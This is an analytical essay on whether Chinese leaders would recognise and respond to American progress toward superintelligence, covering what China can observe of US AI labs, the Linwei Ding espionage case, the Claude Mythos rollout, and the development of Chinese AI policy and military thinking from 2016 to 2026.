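# Whether China Will Recognise and Respond to American Progress Towards Superintelligence

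## The question and the background it needs

The United States and China are the two leading powers in artificial intelligence (AI). Several American companies say they intend to build systems that outperform people at most or all intellectual work, and there is now a large literature on what other countries, mainly China, would do if one of those companies came close. China's leaders might notice American progress early, late or not at all. Once they noticed, they might race, sabotage, bargain or carry on as before. Analysts disagree about which to expect, and this matters in practice because almost every American plan for advanced AI includes a guess about how China will react.

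### Terms and the state of the technology

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches people at nearly all cognitive work. Translators usually render the Chinese phrase 通用人工智能 as AGI, but it can also mean "general-purpose AI", so its presence in an official document is weak evidence that the document refers to AGI. Qian, in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* (2026), accepts the "general-purpose AI" reading for Chinese policy texts from 2017 but doubts it for those from 2026.

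Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI far better than the best people at nearly all cognitive work. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, suggest that it might be as far above people as people are above frogs or field mice. Since September 2026, the US government has used the term "Super Intelligence" for all AI, not only ASI.

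Many American researchers expect AGI to lead to ASI through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do the next round of research faster. To see how this could widen a lead, suppose an American company is six months ahead of its nearest Chinese competitor when its AI begins to do research at three times the ordinary pace, while the competitor's pace stays the same. A year later, the American company has made three years' worth of progress and the competitor has made one, so the lead has grown to two and a half years. If the competitor can copy or steal the results, the lead grows much less.

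Such a lead might end in a decisive strategic advantage, one large enough for its holder to impose its will on every rival. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, add that the holder must be able to keep the advantage indefinitely, and they doubt that AI can deliver it. The holder would have to reduce the expected damage from nuclear retaliation to a bearable level, which requires a series of difficult technical conditions to hold at once. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, told Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, that nuclear security specialists find the idea hard to accept. China's reaction, though, depends less on whether AI can deliver such an advantage than on what people in Beijing fear. Patell and Guest point out that a government that merely suspects a rival of approaching such an advantage may be tempted to use force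 first.

As of December 2026, the strongest public models are Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4. The best Chinese models are some months behind. AI systems often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and in November 2026 the Riemann hypothesis was proved with AI. AI also writes most of the leading laboratories' code and does a growing share of their research, so recursive self-improvement is arguably in its early stages.

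### What American plans take for granted

To keep the United States ahead, Anthropic's *2028* (2026) urges Washington to tighten export controls on advanced chips and to stop Chinese companies from distilling American models, which means training their own models on the outputs of stronger ones. The company thinks that both measures together could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months for the United States and its allies. Anthropic sells AI models and gains from weaker competitors, so its forecast calls for some caution. It describes Chinese leaders as highly motivated, but its plan relies on them lacking compute, meaning the chips, data centres and power that train and run AI.

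A secret project rests on a different guess, that Chinese intelligence will miss it or learn of it too late. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. Jake Sullivan, formerly the US national security adviser, and Tal Feldman (2026) take up the idea in *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, an essay for Foreign Affairs. They think a "Manhattan Project 2.0" might need the secrecy of a military programme, but they reserve it for a world in which superintelligence is achievable and hard to copy, and China is racing to build it.

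A treaty to slow AI development requires Chinese leaders to take superintelligence seriously, because nobody negotiates such a treaty with a government that thinks superintelligence is a fantasy. An American attempt to build it first, however, is safer if Chinese leaders do not take it seriously. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) estimates that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months, so it proposes a halt that binds both countries. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026), from the group that wrote the earlier forecast AI 2027, describes a world in which American and Chinese government action delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the group wants the two countries to agree on a "verified slowdown".

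Thompson, a journalist, often hears a shorter argument that the United States must slow down but can't unless China does, and that China won't. He says the people who make this argument have often just told him that they are not China experts.

### Passivity and awakening

Scott Alexander set out the passive picture clearly in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, published on Astral Codex Ten in 2025. By his account, China has chosen to be a fast follower, letting a competitor take the risks of going first and then copying what works. Its planners expect to need about ten years to catch up in chip production. Until then, they accept models one or two years behind the American ones, keep the gap from widening by smuggling chips and taking American techniques, and focus on applications such as robots, drones and factories. Alexander infers that the Chinese do not really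 believe in recursive self-improvement or superintelligence. If they did, they could hardly be so relaxed about an American lead of a year or two, since American models might get that far first.

This inference is weaker than it looks, because a government that fully believed the claims about superintelligence but could not get the chips might adopt much the same policy. Other evidence does support the passive picture, however. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* (The Wire China, 2025) that most of China's influential policy advisers did not regard AGI as imminent, and that its top leaders had not made AGI a national target. A year later, Rendall and colleagues still found no clear public sign that China was trying to reach superintelligence first. They also suggest that this calm might last, because leaders with no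 experience of superintelligence are likely to dismiss it as science fiction.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, is the best-known advocate of the opposite assumption. His June 2024 essays, Situational Awareness, predict that the Chinese Communist Party will make extraordinary efforts to compete "if and when the CCP wakes up to AGI". He expected the same publicly visible events to alert both the Party and Washington: the automation of software engineers, ten-trillion-dollar companies, trillion-dollar computing clusters, and a spreading consensus that AGI was near.

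Aschenbrenner also explained how China could start late and still win. It could use chips that its factories could already make, though they would be less efficient. Electricity would be the harder problem, but China had added roughly as much generating capacity in a decade as the United States had in total. China could steal the algorithms it lacked, because American laboratories guarded them so poorly. He compared China to Google, which looked hopelessly behind OpenAI when ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 but was a serious competitor a year and a half later.

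Rendall and colleagues object that Aschenbrenner seems to assume that the United States could reach superintelligence without a Chinese preventive war. This is a little unfair, because he mentions "last-ditch military attempts" at sabotage and, in a footnote, describes a strong incentive to disable an enemy's computing clusters before it is too late. Yet his remedy is to offer China a deal once an American victory has become clear, which requires Chinese leaders to refrain from acting during the most dangerous months beforehand. The awakening story also treats China as somewhat passive.

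Many writers combine the two views. In December 2025 the policy analyst Dean Ball, whom Qian quotes, said "thank god" China did not seem to him very convinced about AGI, but warned that it could be dangerous if China became convinced late. Sullivan and Feldman describe a possible world in which China is not racing, and expect that it would start racing overnight if the United States reached superintelligence. The timing of the switch then matters more than whether it happens. If being ahead helps a country pull further ahead, a government that responds six months too late may be no better placed than one that never responds.

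### Four links and three grades

*Counter-considerations on AI arms races*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, observes that the case for racing bundles several claims together, of which most pass as background assumptions. Predictions about China have the same fault. For American progress to produce a Chinese response, four things have to happen:

- **Seeing.** Accurate information about American systems reaches people in China who can interpret it.
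- **Believing.** The leadership accepts the information and draws the conclusion that it supports.
- **Deciding.** The leadership chooses to act, at the expense of other things it wants.
- **Being able.** China has the chips, power, talent, spies, weapons or bargaining position that the chosen action demands.

China would look passive from the outside if any link in this chain failed. Alexander attributes the failure to disbelief and Anthropic attributes it to inability, while the planner of a secret project hopes China won't notice the work. Some of these failures would last longer than others. One defector or leaked document can reveal a secret project, and a sufficiently alarming demonstration might change minds within a week, but a shortage of advanced chips takes years to fix.

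A response here is an action that a government takes, despite substantial expense or risk, because it has recognised a rival's lead. The government may try to catch up, defend itself, negotiate, or stop the rival's project. Mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), a proposed deterrence regime, relies on the threat of that last response.

Recognition has three levels. A government may recognise that AI matters, that the United States leads in a given capability, or that this lead could end in superintelligence. A government can reach one level without the next. In a hypothetical case, a government has treated AI as a priority for years and has subsidised its use in factories and hospitals. Its intelligence service now reports that a company in a rival country has built a model much better at breaking into computer networks than anything available at home. The cabinet believes the report, orders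 emergency repairs to the electricity grid and the banks, and pays its own companies to build a similar model. But its members see the model as a superior weapon, and none of them considers that it might help to design its successor.

That government has recognised the importance of AI and a specific foreign lead, and has spent heavily in response, but it has not recognised a path to superintelligence. An observer who saw only the emergency repairs could easily conclude that it had "woken up", and wrongly expect it to bomb data centres or propose a treaty on superintelligence.

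### Who decides in China

"Beijing" is shorthand for a set of institutions with different powers and different access to information. Asia Society's *Decoding Chinese Politics* describes a basic division in which the Communist Party decides policy, the state carries it out and the military defends both Party and country. Xi Jinping heads all three. The Party's top body is the seven-member Politburo Standing Committee, followed by the full Politburo, which has about two dozen senior officials.

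The Politburo regularly holds study sessions, where an outside specialist lectures and Xi then gives instructions. Geopolitechs' *China Sets Ambitious Agenda for AI in High-Level CPC Politburo Study* covers an April 2025 session on AI, where the engineer Zheng Nanning of Xi'an Jiaotong University spoke. These sessions show which subjects the leaders think worth studying and which specialists they consult, though they do not make law.

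The State Council, China's cabinet under Premier Li Qiang, issued the two major plans for developing AI, in 2017 and 2025. *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?* (2026) explains this in a guide to the bureaucracy that its author, Sheehan, calls partly informed speculation. The National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency under the State Council, has apparently coordinated AI policy across ministries since ChatGPT arrived, though the government never announced this role. The Five-Year Plan sets the direction for all of these bodies. DigiChina's *Forum* (2026) describes the fifteenth plan, published in March 2026, as a central orienting document for policy through 2030.

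The Cyberspace Administration of China sets most of the rules for AI products. It requires companies to register their models and test them before release. For years its chief concern was political content, but Sheehan reports that over roughly the past two years it has also turned to AI-enabled cyberattacks and other dangers, and that bodies under it have begun to write about loss of human control. The agency is close to the top leadership because it serves as the office of a Party commission that Xi once chaired. Asia Society says he handed the commission to his close aide Cai Qi in 2023.

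The Central Science and Technology Commission, also a Party body, dates from 2023. Its task, according to the official text summarised in China Policy's *Details of new Central SciTech Commission revealed*, is to deliberate on major national strategies and plans for science and to coordinate the whole research system. It absorbed several older groups, which Asia Society judges significantly weakened the State Council's influence over science policy. If China mounted a national programme to build AGI, the plan would probably take shape here, perhaps leaving few public traces. The Party did not announce who led the commission until 2024, when a state news report identified Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang as its head, according to Zheng's *China reveals Ding Xuexiang as head of Communist Party science and technology*. IGCC's *Reading the Tea Leaves on China's New Central Science and Technology Commission*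 found few other formal disclosures about the commission more than a year after its founding.

Two institutions matter for China's ability to spy and to use force. The Ministry of State Security is the civilian foreign intelligence service, so it is a likely channel for information that American companies keep secret. According to Sheehan, it also helps test AI for cyber vulnerabilities. The People's Liberation Army, the Party's armed force, answers to the Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs. The commission has its own departments for equipment and for science and technology.

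Much of what outsiders know about the leaders' views appears in Qiushi, the theoretical journal of the Party's Central Committee, though the journal itself makes no decisions. A speech by Xi printed there is an authoritative text, meaning that it binds or instructs officials, whereas a professor's article in the same issue is an opinion that the editors were willing to publish. The journal often prints Xi's speeches months after he gave them, so the issue date can be a poor guide to when he reached a view.

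## What China can see of American AI progress

American AI companies sell to the public, compete for a small pool of researchers and raise money from investors, so they disclose a great deal. A Chinese analyst can follow much of their progress from public sources, without help from the Ministry of State Security. These sources are weakest on the most recent work, which would matter most if advances in AI began to speed up further advances.

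### Open channels

Released models are China's best evidence of American progress, because anyone with access can test them. *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to infiltrate roughly 30 organisations before Anthropic noticed. Hackers learn what an American model can do by using it, as do companies that distil it by training their own models on its outputs. But they don't learn how long the developer had been using the model before releasing it.

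Developers usually publish a system card with each new model. The card for Claude Mythos Preview runs to more than 240 pages. These documents give test scores and the company's own judgement of the model's dangers, but little detail about how the company trained it. Anthropic also cut passages from the public version of its risk report on Mythos, partly to protect commercial secrets.

Financial documents can show the scale of American companies' AI work, but not what their models can do. Anthropic's stock-market listing in November 2026 requires it to publish regular accounts, from which outsiders can learn what it spends on compute. The figures appear weeks or months after the money is spent.

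Data centres give earlier warning. A large site needs land, building permits and a grid connection long before any chip runs there, and satellites can photograph the construction. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) proposes that American intelligence track Chinese AI through grid data on data centres' electricity use. Chinese analysts could try the same method on American sites to get a fair idea of how much compute a company has, but a building that trains a new model looks much like one that answers customers' questions.

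Researchers who return to China know things that no document contains, such as which experiments failed and which ideas their colleagues expect to work next. This knowledge starts to go out of date when they leave, and it covers mainly what they worked on. What they pass on is hard to document unless it leads to a court case.

### The Ding case

Linwei Ding, a Chinese national, joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he uploaded more than two thousand pages of confidential material to his personal cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. The files described Google's custom AI chips and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as a supercomputer.

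While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and then founded another. He told investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. In late 2023 he applied to a "talent plan" in Shanghai, a government scheme that encourages skilled people to come to China, and promised to help bring the country's computing infrastructure up to the international level. That December, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded the files to his own computer.

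In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding, a former Google engineer, on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. The judge threw out the espionage counts in August because the evidence did not show that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government (Reuters, 2026, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*). He called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (Law360, *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*). In September he sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). In October the US government imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities with ties to Ding (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*).

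The case is weak evidence of a campaign directed from Beijing, but it shows that one employee could copy the plans of a leading AI supercomputer over the course of a year. Those plans would help a Chinese company build a similar machine, but nobody could learn from them how close Google was to AGI. Only thieves who get caught end up in court, so the case of a clumsy amateur is a poor guide to what professional spies have obtained.

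### Claude Mythos Preview

Laboratories use some models only internally and give others only to chosen partners. Claude Mythos Preview, whose history is unusually well dated, began as an internal model, reached a few early customers by late March 2026 and was officially released to selected organisations in April.

According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company gave its staff access to an early version of the model on 24 February 2026. It had first spent 24 hours checking that the model would not damage its internal systems, a precaution it had never taken before. It did not publicly announce this internal release.

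The secret lasted a month, until Nolan revealed on 26 March that Anthropic had left close to 3,000 unpublished files in a data store that anyone could search. One was a draft announcement of a fully trained model "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities". Anthropic confirmed that a small group of customers was already testing the model, which it considered "a step change". From that evening, any reader of Fortune could know that the model existed, what it was good at and how highly Anthropic rated it. An intelligence service that looks for unsecured data stores might have found out sooner.

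The official account followed on 7 April. The system card reported that Mythos could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help, and that Anthropic had therefore decided against a general release. Partners would use the model to secure their own software, and Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* names the first of them, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase. *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (Willison, 2026) noted that the model had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities. Everyone else could read these claims but had no authorised way to test them.

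Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reports that a handful of members of a private online forum got into Mythos on the day it was announced and kept using it. According to Fortune (2026), one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group used information that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training start-up, to guess where the model was. A competent intelligence service could presumably have done the same.

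On 9 June Anthropic released a newer model of the same class in two forms, Claude Fable 5 for the public and Claude Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, for trusted partners. Three days later the US government ordered the company to bar foreign nationals from both, and Anthropic switched them off for everyone, according to The Next Web's *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models*. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, after the government lifted the controls, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026).

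An outsider relying on public sources therefore learned of Mythos after 30 days, could read a detailed description of it after 42, and could test a comparable model, Fable 5, after 105. That test was incomplete because Fable 5's safeguards blocked high-risk work in cybersecurity and biology.

Anthropic kept secret how it had made the advance. Its system card reported gains above the earlier trend, which might suggest that AI had begun to speed up its own development. Anthropic denied this and credited human researchers, in a passage reproduced in *Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card*, but said it could not publish its most direct evidence because the details were "research-sensitive". It concluded that Mythos did not compress two years of progress into one, though with less confidence than for any earlier model. Anyone in Beijing looking for signs of recursive self-improvement would have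 most wanted to check this conclusion, but had to rely on Anthropic's account.

Other models have been restricted as Mythos was. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a study of 375 model releases by four American companies, lists GPT-5.5 Cyber and GPT Rosalind among those released only to selected users in the first five months of 2026. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* expects companies to withhold more models, because a company whose AI speeds up research has a strong reason to keep that AI to itself. Outsiders could therefore see less and less of the most capable systems.

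### Results from unreleased models

Laboratories also like to show what their unreleased models can do. In October 2026 Anthropic published *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, which refuted a widely used assumption about how long computers must take to solve a basic logic problem. The company disclosed that an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm on 16 October, without human input. On 18 October OpenAI's models found a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The company published the proof only eight days later in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*.

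On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, a kind of encryption meant to resist quantum computers. These results also came from an internal Claude model, according to The Record's *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026).

A proof is better evidence for a foreign observer than a test score, because the observer can check it without having the model. OpenAI's proof and the proofs in Anthropic's cryptography papers were written in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step. A mathematician in Beijing could confirm within days of publication that an American system had solved the problem.

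However, a proof shows only the minimum a model can do. It doesn't show how many other problems the model failed to solve, what the attempt cost or how the company trained the model. The company also decides what to publish. It gains prestige, customers and recruits by announcing that its model proved a famous theorem, but it would have less reason to announce a better method for training AI, and a government might forbid it to announce a new weapon.

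### Could a superintelligence project stay unnoticed?

A secret project on the scale American planners have in mind would need many of the best researchers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* estimates that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, of whom probably only hundreds are critical to the most advanced work. If several hundred well-known people stopped publishing and changed jobs, rivals would probably notice. In 1942, a Soviet physicist inferred that American physicists were working on a bomb because they had stopped publishing.

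People who joined a secret project could also leak information about it. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) describes lasting secrecy as unlikely. It lists human error, ideology, bribery and extortion as ways information could escape, and notes that key information leaked from the Manhattan Project to the Soviet Union.

The buildings would be no easier to hide. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that the larger the investments in a known project, the less likely a participant is to be hiding another of similar size. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which proposed the MAIM regime, considers putting data centres deep underground to protect them from missiles, and expects this to raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Excavation on that scale would attract attention. Secrecy measures can also attract attention. In June 2026, the US government's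 attempt to keep two models away from foreigners led to a worldwide shutdown that every user could see.

There are two ways around these difficulties. A few researchers with ordinary hardware might develop a different approach to machine intelligence, and *An International Agreement* concedes that intelligence services could miss them. The more likely way is for a company that everybody already watches to pursue superintelligence with its existing data centres and staff while it continues to sell ordinary products. China would know about the company and its stated ambitions, but could still miss the moment when its research began to accelerate.

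### Judging how close a project is

Governments and experts have often misjudged a rival's progress even when they knew the rival was working on the problem. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* notes that several Manhattan Project scientists later blamed their haste on inaccurate estimates of German and Soviet progress. It also cites evidence that Western observers have overestimated Chinese AI.

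People inside a laboratory can also misjudge what its models can do. In the first weeks of internal use, some Anthropic employees reported that Mythos had made major research contributions on its own, but the company found on closer inspection that these claims did not hold up. A spy who accurately passed on those reports would have misled Beijing.

How well rivals can track American progress depends partly on where it comes from. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, think visibility is probably high as long as the most advanced training requires many thousands of chips, but warn that this could change. If a company improves its models mainly by building larger computing clusters, rivals can make a reasonable forecast by counting buildings and power lines, but satellite images would not show that a better algorithm was producing a much stronger model in the same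 building.

Spies could fill part of the gap. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) accepts that models kept inside a laboratory are harder to monitor than released ones, but suggests hacking, informants and whistleblowers as ways to learn what they can do. It rates hacking as moderately feasible, within one to three years. An algorithm may also be easier to steal than a data centre is to copy, since one employee can remember the main idea. Stealing algorithms would become harder as AI took over the research, because fewer people would understand the latest advances. The automated researchers would need a great deal of compute, but to outsiders their work would look like ordinary service to customers.

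What China can see also depends on security at American laboratories. Barnett and Scher point out that a regime of mutual threats needs laboratories secure enough to keep terrorists out but open enough for rival governments to see in. No one has a reliable way to do both. Better security would protect the American lead, but it would also leave Chinese leaders guessing how large that lead was.

As research sped up, a delay of the same length would hide more progress. If a laboratory's AI did research at three times the ordinary pace, the six weeks between the first internal use of Mythos and its system card would hide eighteen weeks of ordinary progress, and the fifteen weeks before the public could test a comparable model would hide about ten months.

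## How Chinese thinking about AI developed from 2016 to early 2026

China's leaders have had good public information about foreign AI for at least a decade. Their plans, speeches and military writings show how they interpreted it, but the wording is often vague enough to support opposite conclusions.

### AlphaGo and the 2017 plan

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google's subsidiary DeepMind, beat the South Korean master Lee Sedol by four games to one at Go, a board game that the Chinese have played for thousands of years. Most Americans barely noticed, but more than 280 million people in China watched, according to Asia Society. In May 2017 AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the world's best player, in the Chinese town of Wuzhen. *AlphaGo and Beyond* (Kania, 2017) reports that censors had forbidden Chinese websites to stream the match live.

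Two months later the State Council issued the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. Quartz reported that two professors who had advised the government on AI thought the Go defeats had contributed to it. Many writers have since called AlphaGo China's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that alarmed Americans in 1957. CFR, an American foreign-policy think tank, explains the comparison by saying that China learned from Lee's defeat that AI would be critical to economic and military power, and that the West was ahead. These lessons amount to the first two levels of recognition. The matches gave people little reason to think about superintelligence, because AlphaGo could only play Go.

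The plan, in DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), acknowledges that China lacked "major original results" in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips, among other things. It set goals for China to keep pace with the most advanced countries by 2020, lead in some technologies by 2025 and become "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030, with a core AI industry worth more than a trillion yuan.

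Axios' *China declares AI war with U.S* (2017) treated this as a challenge to the United States. Creemers, Triolo and colleagues (2017), who translated the plan, were calmer. In *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI*, they argued that it was not a moonshot, because the American Moon programme had one clear goal and the Chinese plan was more like a wish list. They thought that the Ministry of Science and Technology, which was losing influence, had pushed the plan partly to stay relevant, and that the drafters cared most about domestic problems, such as the cost of healthcare in an ageing country.

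They did expect considerable money to follow, but it is unclear how much did. In early 2025 ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and politics, published a dialogue between a "Believer" and a "Skeptic" on whether China was racing to AGI. The Skeptic puts spending on the government's AI "megaproject" at only $300 million, split among dozens of small research projects.

Xi Jinping emphasised practical uses of AI in one statement in the autumn of 2018 and frontier research in another. In September he wrote to a conference in Shanghai about better public services and city management, according to DigiChina's *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy*. In October he told a Politburo study session that scientists should "bravely venture into the uncharted zones of AI’s frontiers", as translated in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*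 (Johnson, 2025). Analysts can therefore quote him to argue either that Beijing wants useful applications or that it wants breakthroughs.

### "Intelligentised" warfare

The People's Liberation Army (PLA) usually learns from other countries' wars, but Kania found that AlphaGo had shaped its early thinking about AI. The military held high-level seminars on AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol, because a program that could out-plan a Go champion suggested that a similar program could help a commander. Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, who ran the Central Military Commission's science and technology commission, expected AI to change how units fight and what equipment they use. Some PLA thinkers foresaw a battlefield "singularity", when combat would move too fast for human decisions and keeping people in control of weapons would be a handicap.

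In 2020 Xi summed up the modernisation of the armed forces as "mechanization, informatization, and intelligentization". According to *The People’s Liberation Army’s Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026), mechanisation supplies enough modern weapons, and informatisation links these weapons together and collects digital data from them. Intelligentisation then adds AI to manage the data, automate the weapons and speed up decisions. Xi's deadline for a "world-class" military is the middle of the century, which is slow for anyone who expects superintelligence within a few years.

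For this RAND study, Wang and colleagues reviewed more than 100 articles from PLA-linked publications between January 2024 and July 2025. The main subject was the kill chain, the sequence of steps from finding a target to destroying it. PLA Daily, the military's official newspaper, ran one or two articles a month on how AI could strengthen the kill chain. Military writers also worried about scarce data and about commanders who do not understand AI, but they paid little attention to escalation or to AI acting outside human control. But CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that many Chinese military experts were uneasy about using untrustworthy AI in war.

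*Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* (Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng, 2025), which filled a page of PLA Daily on 21 January 2025, went much further. Both men work at the PLA's National Defense University, and Hu, who held the rank of major general, was the chief designer of its first large computer wargaming system. They argue that speeding up scientific and technological progress would be a more important effect of AGI than improving existing weapons, which is commonly seen as its only effect. They warn that AGI could favour the attacker so strongly that striking first becomes the best defence, and they doubt that people could control a system more intelligent than themselves. Their closing advice includes guarding against an adversary's "AGI surprise strike".

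*Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* is only limited evidence that the PLA has begun to take AGI seriously. PLA Daily's editors check articles for agreement with military and Party positions, so they evidently found the idea acceptable, but the article expresses two professors' opinion and doesn't bind anyone. Its translator found no visible follow-up in 2025 or 2026, when military writers turned to procurement and using DeepSeek's models. By comparison, PLA Daily must have printed about twenty to forty articles on kill chains over the nineteen months of the RAND study.

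### The Politburo and the translation of 通用人工智能

In April 2023, five months after the release of ChatGPT, the Politburo called for the development of 通用人工智能 and an "innovation ecosystem" for it. According to ChinaTalk, the top leaders had never used the term before. It can be translated as either "AGI" or "general-purpose AI", so it is unclear whether they were endorsing AGI.

William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang, who study Chinese AI at CSET, told Kuo, an interviewer for The Diplomat, that it was no longer in dispute that the Chinese term for AGI means the same as the English one. The researcher Pei Wang proposed the Chinese term for the concept that his colleague Ben Goertzel popularised in English as AGI in the early 2000s. Hannas and Chang's team has studied thousands of Chinese documents on AI and finds that their writers use the two terms interchangeably, often putting "AGI" in parentheses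 after the Chinese.

This is good evidence of what researchers mean, but officials may mean something less ambitious. In April 2025, a state research institute for the electronics industry described the 通用人工智能 "industry" and illustrated its growth with sales of large language models (CCID 2025). These products already had customers, so the term cannot have meant AGI here. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology included 通用人工智能 in a funding round alongside humanoid robots, brain-computer interfaces and the metaverse. According to ChinaTalk, the projects' target was data centres with 1,024 AI chips each, while American companies were building clusters of 100,000.

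How readers understand one phrase in the 2017 plan depends heavily on the translation. In a list of theories that scientists should research, the plan includes a subject that DigiChina's translators called "common AI", Johnson called "general artificial intelligence", and Chan (2026), in *Does China care about AGI?*, called "AGI". A reader who saw only Chan's translation might conclude that China had been pursuing AGI for five years before ChatGPT.

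After the 2023 meeting, the Party newspaper People's Daily printed an article explaining the term "general AI". It contrasted general AI with "specialised" AI, which can do only one kind of task, and said the general kind was still in its early stages. ChinaTalk therefore infers that the Politburo meant versatile systems rather than ones that outthink people. The longer extract that Chan translates is less clear. Its writer equates general AI with "strong AI", a common name for human-level AI, and says it generalises as people do. But the writer's example is a system that combines text, images and speech and handles unfamiliar tasks, which good chatbots could do soon afterwards. The writer may have seen no need to choose between the two meanings.

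If the Politburo meant AGI, China's leaders made human-level AI a goal within months of ChatGPT's release, and a shortage of compute explains their slow progress better than a lack of interest does. An American plan that relies on their indifference would then be based on a mistranslation. If the Politburo meant general-purpose AI, China's leaders wanted something like ChatGPT for Chinese factories and offices, and they might take an American announcement of AGI to mean that the US had built a better product.

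Even the view that Beijing seeks AGI does not extend to the third level of recognition, that the American lead could end in superintelligence. Johnson argues for that view in detail but cites no state document that predicts such an outcome.

### DeepSeek and the AI+ initiative

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which Johnson describes as the first Chinese model widely credited as a frontier breakthrough. AlphaGo had shown China how far behind it was, but DeepSeek encouraged the belief that a small Chinese company could keep up with the Americans on a fraction of their compute. According to ChinaTalk, the investor Allen Zhu, who had dismissed believers in AGI as "delusional" a year earlier, admitted that DeepSeek was almost making him believe in it.

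Within weeks DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had met both Premier Li Qiang and Xi. Gao Wen, a computer scientist who once briefed Xi on AI, wrote in People's Daily that the technology was passing from "weak" to "strong" AI. The sceptic in ChinaTalk's dialogue gives these events little weight, because hardware companies such as Huawei and BYD got the best seats at Xi's meeting and the main message was that private business was back in favour. Li and Liang reportedly discussed the government's annual work report, which then promised wider use of large models and more AI in phones and computers. Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang, who heads the Central Science and Technology Commission, had said that China would not "blindly follow trends or engage in unrestrained international competition".

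At the Politburo's study session on AI in April 2025, Xi called AI a "strategic technology" that would lead a new industrial transformation, and he urged his colleagues to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage". He also wanted China to control its own basic hardware and software. Johnson regards the speech as a tacit endorsement of AGI, but Chan points out that Xi did not mention AGI. The omission is significant because the Politburo had used the term two years earlier, and DeepSeek's success had given Xi a good occasion to repeat it.

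The AI+ initiative, which aims to spread AI through the economy, appeared in the government's work report for 2024, as ChinaTalk notes. China's State Council issued guidance on carrying it out in August 2025. The guidance, *国务院关于深入实施“人工智能+”行动的意见* (2025), sets targets for the use of AI devices and agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own). Adoption should pass 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030, and by 2035 China should have entered a new stage of "intelligent economy and intelligent society". Chan compares AI+ with the Internet+ initiative of 2015, which promoted a technology that already existed.

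The drafters also expected AI to change how people live and work and to bring a "revolutionary leap" in productive forces, and they put scientific discovery first among the initiative's tasks. Johnson takes this language as proof that AGI has become a national goal, but every numerical target concerns how many people use AI. A government that expected AGI before 2030 would probably have set some targets for what the models could do.

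### What the companies want

The heads of several Chinese AI companies speak about AGI as openly as their American counterparts. Liang said in a 2024 interview, "Our destination is AGI". He used the English acronym, so he did not mean "general-purpose" AI. Yang Zhilin, the founder of Moonshot AI, called AGI the only meaningful thing to do in the next ten years. Zhang Peng, who runs Zhipu (also known as Z.ai), has said that the company exists to find out what AGI ultimately is. In an interview quoted by Qian, he described a machine that acts in the world, learns from the results and modifies its own model in a closed loop. But Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, considers today's best AI far from AGI and doubts that anyone knows how to get there.

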